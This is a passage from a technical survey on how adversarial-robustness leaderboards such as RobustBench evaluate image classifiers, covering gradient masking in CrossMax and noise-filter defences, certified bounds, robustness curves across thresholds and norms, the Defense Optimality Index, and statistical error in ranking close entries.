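The defence makes copies of each image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, and feeds the stack of copies to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, which a rule called CrossMax combines. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that the layer's top class scores 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the k-th highest result as the class's final score.

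Here is an invented example with three layers, using the second-highest score (the released code uses the third-highest):

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from layer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits from layer B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Logits from layer C | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 3.3 | **3.7** | 1.7 |
| CrossMax | **0** | −2 | −3 |

Layers A and B favour cat, and an attacker has made layer C very confident of dog. The average picks dog, but CrossMax still picks cat. This is a sensible safeguard against one compromised layer, but small changes to layer C's logits now have no effect on any of the three final scores, so the gradient through that layer is zero.

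There was some reason to expect the defence to hold up. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack. They had also started from a blank image and changed it, without any limit, until the model assigned high confidence to a chosen class. When the class was "cat", the result had cat-like features. Robust models often produce such features, so this suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues ran two existing tests for gradient masking, and the defence's original evaluation failed both. In one, they plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of sharp spikes, where gradient-based attacks get stuck. Holding the random choices fixed made the surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum, so randomness was not the only cause.

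The second test replaced the network's final layer with one trained so that every image had a nearby adversarial example, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed every time because the examples are known to exist, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

The designers had not released the models behind their highest figures, so Zhang and colleagues trained new ones with the public code and attacked them on 100 test images from each dataset. They included images that the model had misclassified without an attack, because a random model may get the same image right on the next run. Each result is the average of ten runs:

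| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … run on a version that averages the logits, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

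Removing CrossMax while searching for the perturbation improved the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. With plain averages instead, every layer contributes to the gradient, and many of the resulting examples also fool the full defence. The attack also used more steps, up to 100 random runs per gradient, and a loss based on logits instead of probabilities. All of these techniques already existed. The second attack, developed independently by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, used APGD and briefly allowed perturbations of three times the threshold before shrinking them to the permitted size. By itself, it reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%.

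A sample of 100 images is too small for a precise score but more than enough to detect a drop of 50 points. The larger, unreleased models might have kept somewhat more accuracy. The case also settles one direction of the argument about cat-like images, by showing that interpretable gradients don't make a model robust, even though robust models often have them. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had already shown this.

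The first version of the re-evaluation had its own error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore grow with each attack, and some perturbations were ten times the allowed size. Fort, one of the designers, found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

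### Noise, filters and diffusion models

RobustBench would have excluded "Ensemble everything everywhere" because that defence adds noise at test time. The same rule applies to the June 2026 defence by Stalder, Grewe and colleagues in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. They claim second place under AutoAttack and third place overall.

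Stalder and colleagues combine adversarial training with preprocessing that adds random noise to every colour value and then applies a bilateral filter up to 100 times. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46/255, nearly six times the threshold of 8/255. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those of similar colour, so it smooths surfaces while keeping edges sharp.

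The argument for combining noise with filtering is that each handles a kind of adversarial region that the other is weak against, so together they should cover more cases. Noise moves an attacked image in a random direction, so if the region of adversarial examples around it is thin, the image will probably land outside. Filtering shrinks the perturbation, which defeats examples that work only when the perturbation is as large as the threshold allows.

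The designers tested their models with standard AutoAttack and with the version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several runs:

| Network | Without preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
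| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The WRN-82-12 without preprocessing is Bartoldson and colleagues' model, trained on three times as many synthetic images.)

Averaging the gradients removes between a quarter and just over half of the apparent gain. It lowers the largest network's score from 74.32%, which is 0.61 points above the leading model's 73.71%, to 73.00%, which is 0.71 points below it. Stalder and colleagues present the higher score as an improvement on the state of the art. The two scores also explain the claimed rankings. In RobustBench's April table, only MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score than 74.32%, while 73.00% would come just after MeanSparse's best-known 73.10%.

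That table is older than the paper, so the defence could not have been on it, and the rule against randomness would keep it off a later one. The claimed ranks come from comparing the designers' own results with other people's entries. This comparison is risky because the new defence has not been put through the same independent test as every entry near the top.

Stalder and colleagues built an adaptive attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone, reasoning that zero-mean noise cancels out on average. Across all their attacks, including this one, the preprocessing added at least 5.5 points at the standard threshold. The tests covered their two smaller kinds of network, not the WRN-82-12 behind the headline figure. At larger thresholds, the preprocessing helped much less against the adaptive attack than against the others, and they suspect that the bilateral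 filter masks gradients there.

A stronger attack may be possible with different settings. Their adaptive attack took at most 10 steps, and a separate attack with averaged gradients took 50 steps but used only two runs for each average. Zhang and colleagues needed hundreds of steps and found consistent improvement up to about 100 runs. Omitting the noise also isn't quite the same as averaging over it, because a bilateral filter is not linear, so filtering the noise-free image doesn't generally give the average of the filtered noisy images.

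In experiments on a small network, the choice of attack changed how two defences compared. An adversarially trained version kept 48.1% accuracy under a 10-step APGD attack and 40.3% under the 50-step attack with two-run averages. The best version with noise and filters, which had no adversarial training, fell from 47.3% to 30.8%. The two defences looked about equally good under the weaker attack but were almost ten points apart under the stronger one.

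Diffusion purification is a more elaborate defence based on noise and filtering. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise a little at a time. The defence adds noise to the image to mask the perturbation, cleans the image with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The randomness and the long chain of cleaning steps both make gradients hard to compute. RobustBench's rule against randomness excludes the method.

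Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests of these defences had computed gradients through the cleaning steps incorrectly and had tested each attacked image only once. With correct gradients and enough random runs, robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second testing framework, DiffHammer, independently confirmed the result. Talluri recommends at least 50 random runs per image for such defences. These findings support RobustBench's decision to exclude them, since a standard test with too few runs would have placed them much too high.

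### Bounds that no attack can lower

Gradient masking can't inflate certified accuracy, because the proof covers every perturbation within the threshold, including any that an attack would miss.

The model with near-complete proofs, at rank 92 of the CIFAR-10 table, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The model below it has an accuracy under attack of 29.35%, and the six below that have 7.40% or less. If the proofs are correct, no future attack can move any of these seven above it. None of the 91 models above it has a certified accuracy in the table, so better attacks could in principle still reorder them.

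A ranking by certified accuracy alone would favour models that are easy to analyse, because proofs usually understate the robustness of the others. The leader's 73.71% is more than twice the 32.24%, but its certified accuracy could be very low even if it is not a weak model.

Randomised defences can have proofs too, through a method called randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, often about 1,000, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning class would get at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

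R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The noise in Stalder and colleagues' defence has a σ of about 0.179 when colour values run from 0 to 1. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all got the same label, p would be at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R would be about 0.44, a little less than the ℓ2 threshold of 0.5. Under ℓ∞, this would guarantee the label only for changes of up to about 2/255, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The formula therefore can't confirm or refute the 73.00% that they measured at 8/255, even if the defence used a vote.

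Proofs also depend on software, and a bug in it can make a model look more robust than it is, just as a faulty attack can. Talluri cites *SoundnessBench*, which found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a defence no longer requires new research ideas and has become "mainly an exercise in rigorously applying known techniques" until the defence breaks or nothing is left to try. If so, a program might do much of this work. The 2021 program that assembles an attack for each defence had already beaten AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences.

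Parts of the process are easy to standardise. AutoAttack warns users when a model breaks RobustBench's admission rules. The test with a replaced final layer needs no insight into how a defence works, and anyone can run a separate check on the saved images. Testers can also apply BPDA and gradient averaging routinely, although someone still has to decide which part of the model to replace and with what. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", the decisive step was recognising that CrossMax was the obstacle.

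Talluri's software screens models for gradient masking before it runs attacks that take a lot of computation. He reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. A warning is therefore usually right, but the figure doesn't show how many masked models go unflagged, which matters more for a leaderboard. The software also has a quick score that ranks models by how well their internal features separate the classes, without attacking them. This ranking has a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, which means that, if there are no ties, the two agree on about nine pairs of models in ten. That is useful for a first look but too coarse to separate close entries. Agreement with AutoAttack also can't reveal cases like MeanSparse, where AutoAttack was wrong.

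Language models could take over some of the judgement. In 2025, a group led by Carlini published AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial examples on its own. It contains simplified exercises as well as the code of real research defences. Talluri gives these success rates:

| Agent | Simplified exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
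| With a stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on real defences, so the exercises are a poor guide to practical ability. Talluri attributes the gap to the complicated libraries, conflicting versions and dependence on particular computing environments found in real research code. Much of the difficulty may therefore be in getting a defence to run and computing its gradients correctly. These results are for language models from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

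An agent that breaks only one defence in five could still help a leaderboard, because each success would be easy to verify. The maintainers would only need to obtain the altered images, check that every change is within the threshold, and run the model on them once. The agent's failures would not prove that the other defences are robust.

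## Would the order change at another distance?

RobustBench's main table compares models at a single threshold, 8/255. Models lose accuracy at different rates as the threshold grows, so one that is ahead at 8/255 may be behind at 4/255 or 12/255. Researchers have proposed several scores that use more than one threshold, and some of them would change the order.

### Two models that swap places

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the threshold. It starts at clean accuracy and can only fall or stay level. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it as a replacement for accuracy at a single threshold. (They plot the share of errors instead, so their curves rise.)

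Here are two invented models, U and V, with their smallest adversarial distances for the same five images, in units of 1/255:

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| V | 3 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 17 |

Counting the distances above each threshold gives points on the two curves:

| Threshold | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
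| U | 80% | **80%** | **60%** | 0% | 0% |
| V | 80% | 60% | 40% | **40%** | **20%** |

U leads by 20 points at 8/255. The models tie at 40% at 9/255, and V leads from 10/255 until its last image fails, with a 40-point lead at 12/255. Leaderboards at 8/255 and 12/255 would both be correct, but they would rank the two models in opposite orders.

The robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved that for any two finite lists of thresholds with no value in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every threshold on the first list and the other is more robust at every threshold on the second. They constructed the data for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show how common crossings are.

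### How the training threshold shapes the curve

In adversarial training at 8/255, the attack never goes beyond 8/255. Once the model classifies an image correctly by a clear margin throughout that range, the loss is already small, and moving the boundary further away barely lowers it. Moving the boundary away from the cats can also cause errors on the dogs, because it brings the boundary closer to them. Many images should therefore end up with distances slightly above the training threshold, and the curve should fall more steeply beyond that point. U has this pattern, with distances of 9, 10 and 11. V looks more like a model trained at a larger threshold, which misclassifies some fragile images at small distances but stays correct on the rest at larger ones.

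Risse and colleagues found signs of this in two models trained at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The slope of each model's curve changes at about 0.1. They call this a possible sign of overfitting to the threshold, because a training method can score well by moving images just past the limit without making the classifier behave more sensibly in general. They plotted four datasets and pointed out the change in only two, so the effect may not always be visible.

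### Crossings between real defences

Risse and colleagues also compared five small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ thresholds. Subtracting their error rates from 100% gives these robust accuracies:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | **62%** | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | **43%** | **27%** |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
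| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at a threshold of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three thresholds are within the range commonly used for CIFAR-10, so a designer could pick the one that favors their method. Few papers of the time reported enough thresholds for readers to notice this. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single threshold and only five examined a wide range.

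These networks have two convolutional layers, and none keeps more than 27% accuracy at 8/255. They are too weak to show how often strong leaderboard entries would change places.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the Tsinghua benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues, tested better-known models. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' model at a threshold of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong, Fu and colleagues strongly advise researchers to report curves. However, 0.15 is about 38/255, well above the 25/255 at which perturbations can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, so it is doubtful that the comparison at that threshold measures robustness.

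Another pair in their results crosses below 8/255. Random self-ensemble is a defence that adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions; convex outer polytope trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The attack is the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random self-ensemble | **86.1%** | **4.6/255** | 23.5% |
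| Convex outer polytope | 66.3% | 4.1/255 | **34.3%** |

The first defence starts almost 20 points ahead and is still ahead at the distance where half of its images have failed, but by 8/255 it is nearly 11 points behind. Ranking the defences by median distance would therefore reverse their order at the standard threshold.

### Several levels instead of one

The simplest alternative is to test at a few fixed thresholds. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) proposed four "robustness levels", which allow changes of up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps per colour value under ℓ∞, and changes to 1, 3, 5 or 10 pixels under ℓ0. A model that no attack can fool at the first ℓ∞ level is labelled "1-threshold-safe". They found that the networks and defences they tested were vulnerable at every level, and that a model's robustness could differ greatly between the two norms.

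Their attacks are black-box attacks that search by an evolutionary method. With a method called CMA-ES, the ℓ∞ attack had these success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

CapsNet is harder to fool than ResNet at the first three levels and easier to fool at the last. When the attack searched with differential evolution instead, it succeeded on only 23% of images for CapsNet at level 10, against 82% for ResNet. This method missed most of the adversarial examples, so the order no longer reversed.

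A weak attack can distort a distance score just as badly. In Dong and colleagues' results, random self-ensemble has a median distance of 0.293 under a black-box attack called NES, 16 times its median distance under the basic iterative method. The model's outputs vary randomly, which disrupts NES because it has to estimate gradients from them.

Kotyan and Vargas also ran their attacks without fixing the threshold and concluded that the four levels are a reasonable approximation. Tests at fixed levels are easy to run and to read, but they don't produce a single ranking if the order of the models changes from one level to another. The "safe" labels don't help either, because no model received one.

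### Medians and half-distortion

The median distance gives a single number without requiring a threshold, so the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge could rank models by it. It also remains usable when some attacks fail. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) assigns an infinite distance to any image that the attack could not break. One such image would make the average infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the images have infinite distances.

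However, the median gives little information about the other images. U has a median of 9 and V has a median of 6. V's median would still be 6 if its two most robust images had distances of 60 instead of 14 and 17.

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, use half-distortion, the distance at which a model has lost half of its clean accuracy. They found that the curves of ImageNet models closely follow an exponential decay:

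accuracy at distance D = clean accuracy × e^(−λD), so half-distortion = ln 2 / λ

Here D is the root-mean-square change per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. The formula explained 99% of the variation on average. Two curves of this form can cross at most once, and only if the model with the higher clean accuracy also loses accuracy faster.

One ordinary ResNet-50 in their tests has a clean accuracy of 80.5% and a half-distortion of 0.15 under white-box attack. The figures for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 are 60.8% and 2.56. If both follow the formula, their curves cross at a distance of about 0.06, so the ordinary network is more accurate only below that distance, where perturbations average far less than one step per value. A crossing this close to zero does not matter in practice for a robustness ranking.

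Half-distortion compares each model with its own accuracy before any attack, so it has the same weakness as the attack success rate. If U misclassified image 2 without an attack, it would be a worse model, but its half-distortion would rise from 9 to 10.

### Measuring whole curves for 30 models

The largest recent comparison of curves is *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, most from RobustBench, with 1,000 images per model under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

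They used minimum-norm attacks, which return a distance for each image and so give the whole curve at once. AutoAttack would need a new run for every threshold. Their seven attacks include a new version of APGD that shrinks its threshold after each success and expands it after a failure. Most can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

Running every variant on every image would take too much computation, so a program chose which ones to use. It started with no attacks and repeatedly either added a new one or gave more queries to one already chosen, whichever raised optimality most per query. Optimality is the AttackBench measure of how close an attack comes to the best known distances, and a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries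 per image. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13, where average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points.

These are the results of the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 models that played no part in the selection:

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Models on which it did so at the standard threshold | Average robust accuracy at that threshold, compared with AutoAttack |
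|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack therefore remains slightly better under ℓ∞ at the threshold it was given. The comparison over whole curves also makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is, because Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten thresholds per model and joined the results with straight lines. Those lines lie above the true curve wherever it flattens out as it falls.

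### The area and the Defense Optimality Index

To turn each curve into a score, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under it. With ρ(ε) for the model's robust accuracy at ε:

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_def

The upper limit, ε_def, is the smallest threshold at which every model in the comparison fails on every image. For U and V it is 17/255. Each flat stretch of a curve contributes its height times its width:

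- U: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 7
- V: 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 8

These areas are also the average distances, 35/5 and 40/5.

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides a model's area by that of the "defense frontier", an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image:

DOI = area of the model / area of the frontier

The frontier for U and V takes the larger distance in each column of the first table: 3, 5, 9, 14 and 17. Its area is 48/5 = 9.6, so U has a DOI of 7/9.6 = 73% and V has 8/9.6 = 83%. (The paper's abstract describes the frontier as the highest robustness at each perturbation size. That version would have an area of 9.0 here and would raise both scores without changing their order.)

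The choice of score decides which of the two models wins:

| Score | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | **60%** | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 12/255 | 0% | **40%** |
| Median distance | **9** | 6 |
| Area | 7 | **8** |
| Defense Optimality Index | 73% | **83%** |

### How much the order changed

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at ten distance thresholds. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks across these thresholds. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two.

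These counts compare each model's best and worst ranks anywhere in the range, so they include thresholds that nobody would choose for a leaderboard. At thresholds close to zero, ranking by robust accuracy is nearly the same as ranking by clean accuracy. At very large thresholds, models classify hardly any attacked images correctly, so a few images can change many models' ranks.

It is more informative to compare the order at the standard threshold with the order by DOI. The published tables give both, and this is how many pairs of models stand in opposite orders:

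| Dataset and norm | Standard threshold | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 28 of 190 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 4 of 187 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 of 45 |

(Three CIFAR-10 models have 0% at 8/255, so the three pairs among them are tied and don't count.)

The order at an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 is therefore the most likely to change at another distance. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranks 14th at that threshold, with 62.2% robust accuracy, but third by DOI. A model that Maini and colleagues trained against three norms at once has 58.9% at 0.5, compared with 70.3% for one by Wang and colleagues. It overtakes that model at larger thresholds and has a slightly higher DOI.

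The ℓ∞ ranking on CIFAR-10 hardly changes except at the top. A model by Gowal and colleagues is third at 8/255 with 66.7%, about a point behind the first two, but it has the highest DOI, 87.7% against their 83.8% and 83.7%.

Further down, two models are only 0.3 points apart at 8/255, and the one behind has a DOI of 69.3%, compared with 62.5% for the other. It comes from a paper by Addepalli and colleagues on adversarial training for large perturbations. This fits the expectation that training with a larger threshold makes the curve fall more slowly, although the models may also differ in other ways.

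On ImageNet, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is first at 4/255 and fourth by DOI. Scionis and colleagues show its curve crossing that of a model by Chen and Lee at a larger threshold, and call this the only ℓ∞ case they observed beyond the standard threshold. Other ℓ∞ curves must also cross, because a model that is behind at 8/255 but has a larger area must be ahead at some other threshold. The tables don't show whether that threshold is above or below 8/255.

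Neither of RobustBench's current ℓ∞ leaders is among the 30 models in this study. The highest robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 group at 8/255 is 67.9%, compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. The study therefore can't show whether the first few places in the main table would change at another threshold.

### Ranks under four norms

Changing the norm moved models much further than changing the threshold did. These are the DOI ranks of some of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

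| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | **1** |
| Zhong and colleagues | ℓ0 | **1** | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 16 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | **1** | 12 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
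| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The model that leads under ℓ∞ ranks in the lower half under each of the other norms. Each of the four winners was trained on the norm under which it wins, so part of this pattern reflects their designers' goals. But even among the 12 models trained only on ℓ∞, the ℓ∞ leader ranks tenth under ℓ2, although its DOI is only about six points below the best in that group.

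Training on several norms did not guarantee a high rank under all of them. Maini and colleagues included ℓ∞ in their model's training, but the model ranks 15th under that norm. Rebuffi and colleagues trained only on ℓ∞, and their model is the only one of the 20 to finish in the top eight under all four norms.

The ImageNet ranks are more consistent. All 10 models were trained on ℓ∞, and the three by Singh and colleagues are in the top four under every norm. A model with a high ℓ∞ rank can therefore also be robust under other norms, but a table for one norm can't show when this is the case.

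Göpfert and colleagues explain why the norm can matter so much. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. In the example where cat leads dog by 0.5 and there are 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5 divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 divided by their Euclidean length. The ℓ2 distance is therefore about 55 times the ℓ∞ distance, whatever the image. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the ratio varies from image to image. In their example of a curved boundary, Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola, with every point at the same ℓ2 distance from it. The ℓ2 accuracy drops from 100% to zero in one step, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ accuracies fall in stages.

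Risse and colleagues show that the robustness curves of even two linear classifiers can cross under one norm and not under another, because changing the norm stretches each classifier's curve by its own factor. They also found two real CIFAR-10 models whose order changes between two commonly used thresholds, 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.1 under ℓ2.

### What the index still depends on

Scionis and colleagues present the DOI as a ranking that needs no reference threshold, but it does need a range, and the order can depend on that range. If the integral for U and V stopped at 8/255 instead of 17/255, every distance above 8 would count as 8, and the areas would be 5.8 for U and 5.0 for V. U stays ahead for any upper limit between 3/255 and 13/255, and V leads only above 13/255.

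The index also weights every part of the range equally. An improvement from 20/255 to 21/255 adds as much to the area as one from 3/255 to 4/255, even though a perturbation of 20/255 may already have changed what the picture shows. For this reason Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, insist that testers still need some idea of which perturbations are small, especially when curves cross. Which perturbations count as small depends on the dataset. In a collection of German traffic signs, they found two pictures of different signs only 0.07 apart under ℓ∞, or about 18/255. No classifier can label both correctly and be robust on both at a threshold of 9/255, because an image halfway between them would need two labels.

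A model's score also depends on which models it is compared with. If a third model, W, is added with distances of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 37, the frontier becomes 3, 5, 9, 14 and 37, with an area of 13.6. U's DOI falls from 73% to 51% and V's from 83% to 59%. Their order stays the same because the index divides every area by the same number. Scionis and colleagues keep the scores comparable by publishing a fixed reference set.

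W has an area of 9 and a DOI of 66%, the highest of the three, although it still classifies only one image in five correctly at 4/255. Like any average distance, the DOI can be high for a model that fails on most images at a particular distance.

Finally, the ensembles contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't properly evaluate models with masked gradients or components that have no gradient, so the DOI of such a model could be too high. The rankings were nearly identical at all three query budgets, but this shows only that more queries of the same kind change little. AutoAttack does include an attack that doesn't use gradients, Square Attack, though it is sometimes weak.

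### Keeping the threshold and adding the curve

A fixed threshold lets designers make a definite claim that critics can try to refute. It also excludes from the score distances at which the correct label may have changed. On the evidence so far, replacing it with the DOI would reverse the order of only about 2% of the pairs under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the setting of RobustBench's main table.

The usual objection to curves is the computation they require, which Risse and colleagues described in 2020 as very high for large models and datasets, but this objection has become less serious. On the more robust CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack uses 6,000 to 7,000 queries per image at 8/255 alone, while the largest ensemble in *Adversarial Frontiers* produces the whole curve with 12,000. A tester can often use fewer, because extra queries can only lower a curve. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new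 model at once if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't prove that the new model is worse, since a different attack might lower the established model's curve too.

A leaderboard could keep its ranking at 8/255 and print each model's accuracy curve next to its score. Designers could still train for the threshold, but readers would see any sudden drop just beyond 8/255. The curve would matter more under ℓ2, where 15% of the pairs change order. A reader choosing between two models there would need to decide which distances are relevant before relying on either ranking.

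## How much of the gap between two entries is due to the defence?

The first two entries in RobustBench's main table are 0.61 points apart. The higher score may come from a better defence, or from luck with the test images, a different attack, more training data, a larger network or longer training. Luck usually changes a score by less than a point, while training data can change it by more than ten.

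### Sampling error

The leader's 73.71% means that it kept the right label on 7,371 of 10,000 test images. Another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If the test images are a random draw from a large stock of such photographs, the standard error of a score p on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7371 × 0.2629 / 10,000) = 0.44 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.9 points, so it runs from 72.8% to 74.6% and includes the second entry's 73.10%.

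ImageNet scores are less precise because Croce and colleagues test models on only 5,000 images there. The top model's score of 59.68% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points.

Most adjacent entries in the main table are much closer together than the first two. Among the top 50 entries, the median gap between one rank and the next is 0.23 points, or 23 images. The 11 models ranked 40 to 50 are within 0.72 points of each other.

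### Comparing two models on the same images

One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Both models are tested on the same images, so if the set contains many blurry ones, both scores fall. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by counting only the images on which the two models' results differ.

Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. For the top two entries b − c is 61, but the table doesn't give b and c separately. These are the results for three assumed rates of disagreement:

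| Images on which the models disagree | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 5% | 281 | 220 | 0.17 to 1.05 |
| about 10% | 531 | 470 | −0.01 to 1.23 |
| about 20% | 1,031 | 970 | −0.27 to 1.49 |

If exactly one of the two models is correct on 5% of the images, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but if that share is 10%, the confidence interval for the gap just includes zero. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the interval would be 0.61 ± 1.22 points, which is far too wide to separate them.

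The second entry is the first entry's network with the MeanSparse operator added, so the two probably disagree on few images. But their scores come from different attacks, and the 73.10% comes from one that works around the operator. A paired test can rule out luck with the images, but the gap could still come from a difference in how strong the attacks were.

A typical gap of 23 images is distinguishable from chance only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 140 of the 10,000 images. Two networks trained separately by different groups are unlikely to agree that closely. Anyone with both sets of weights could count the disagreements, and if the leaderboard published its results for each image, readers could count them without running the models.

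### Seeds, thresholds and shortened tests

AutoAttack starts from random points, and its Square Attack makes random changes, so two runs can give different scores. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models. The standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000, so this variation matters only when two entries are nearly tied.

Training is random too, and this randomness has a larger effect. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained each of 21 methods three times on CIFAR-10. The median standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was 0.22 points, about the typical gap between neighbours in the top 50. RobustBench scores one set of weights per entry, so readers can't see this variation.

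The seven entries tested at 0.031 instead of 8/255 have a small advantage, because 0.031 is smaller by 0.095/255. TRADES, one of the seven, is at rank 67, and its accuracy falls from 84.92% without an attack to 53.08% at 0.031. If accuracy fell linearly with distance, testing TRADES at 8/255 would lower its accuracy by about 0.4 points and its rank by one place.

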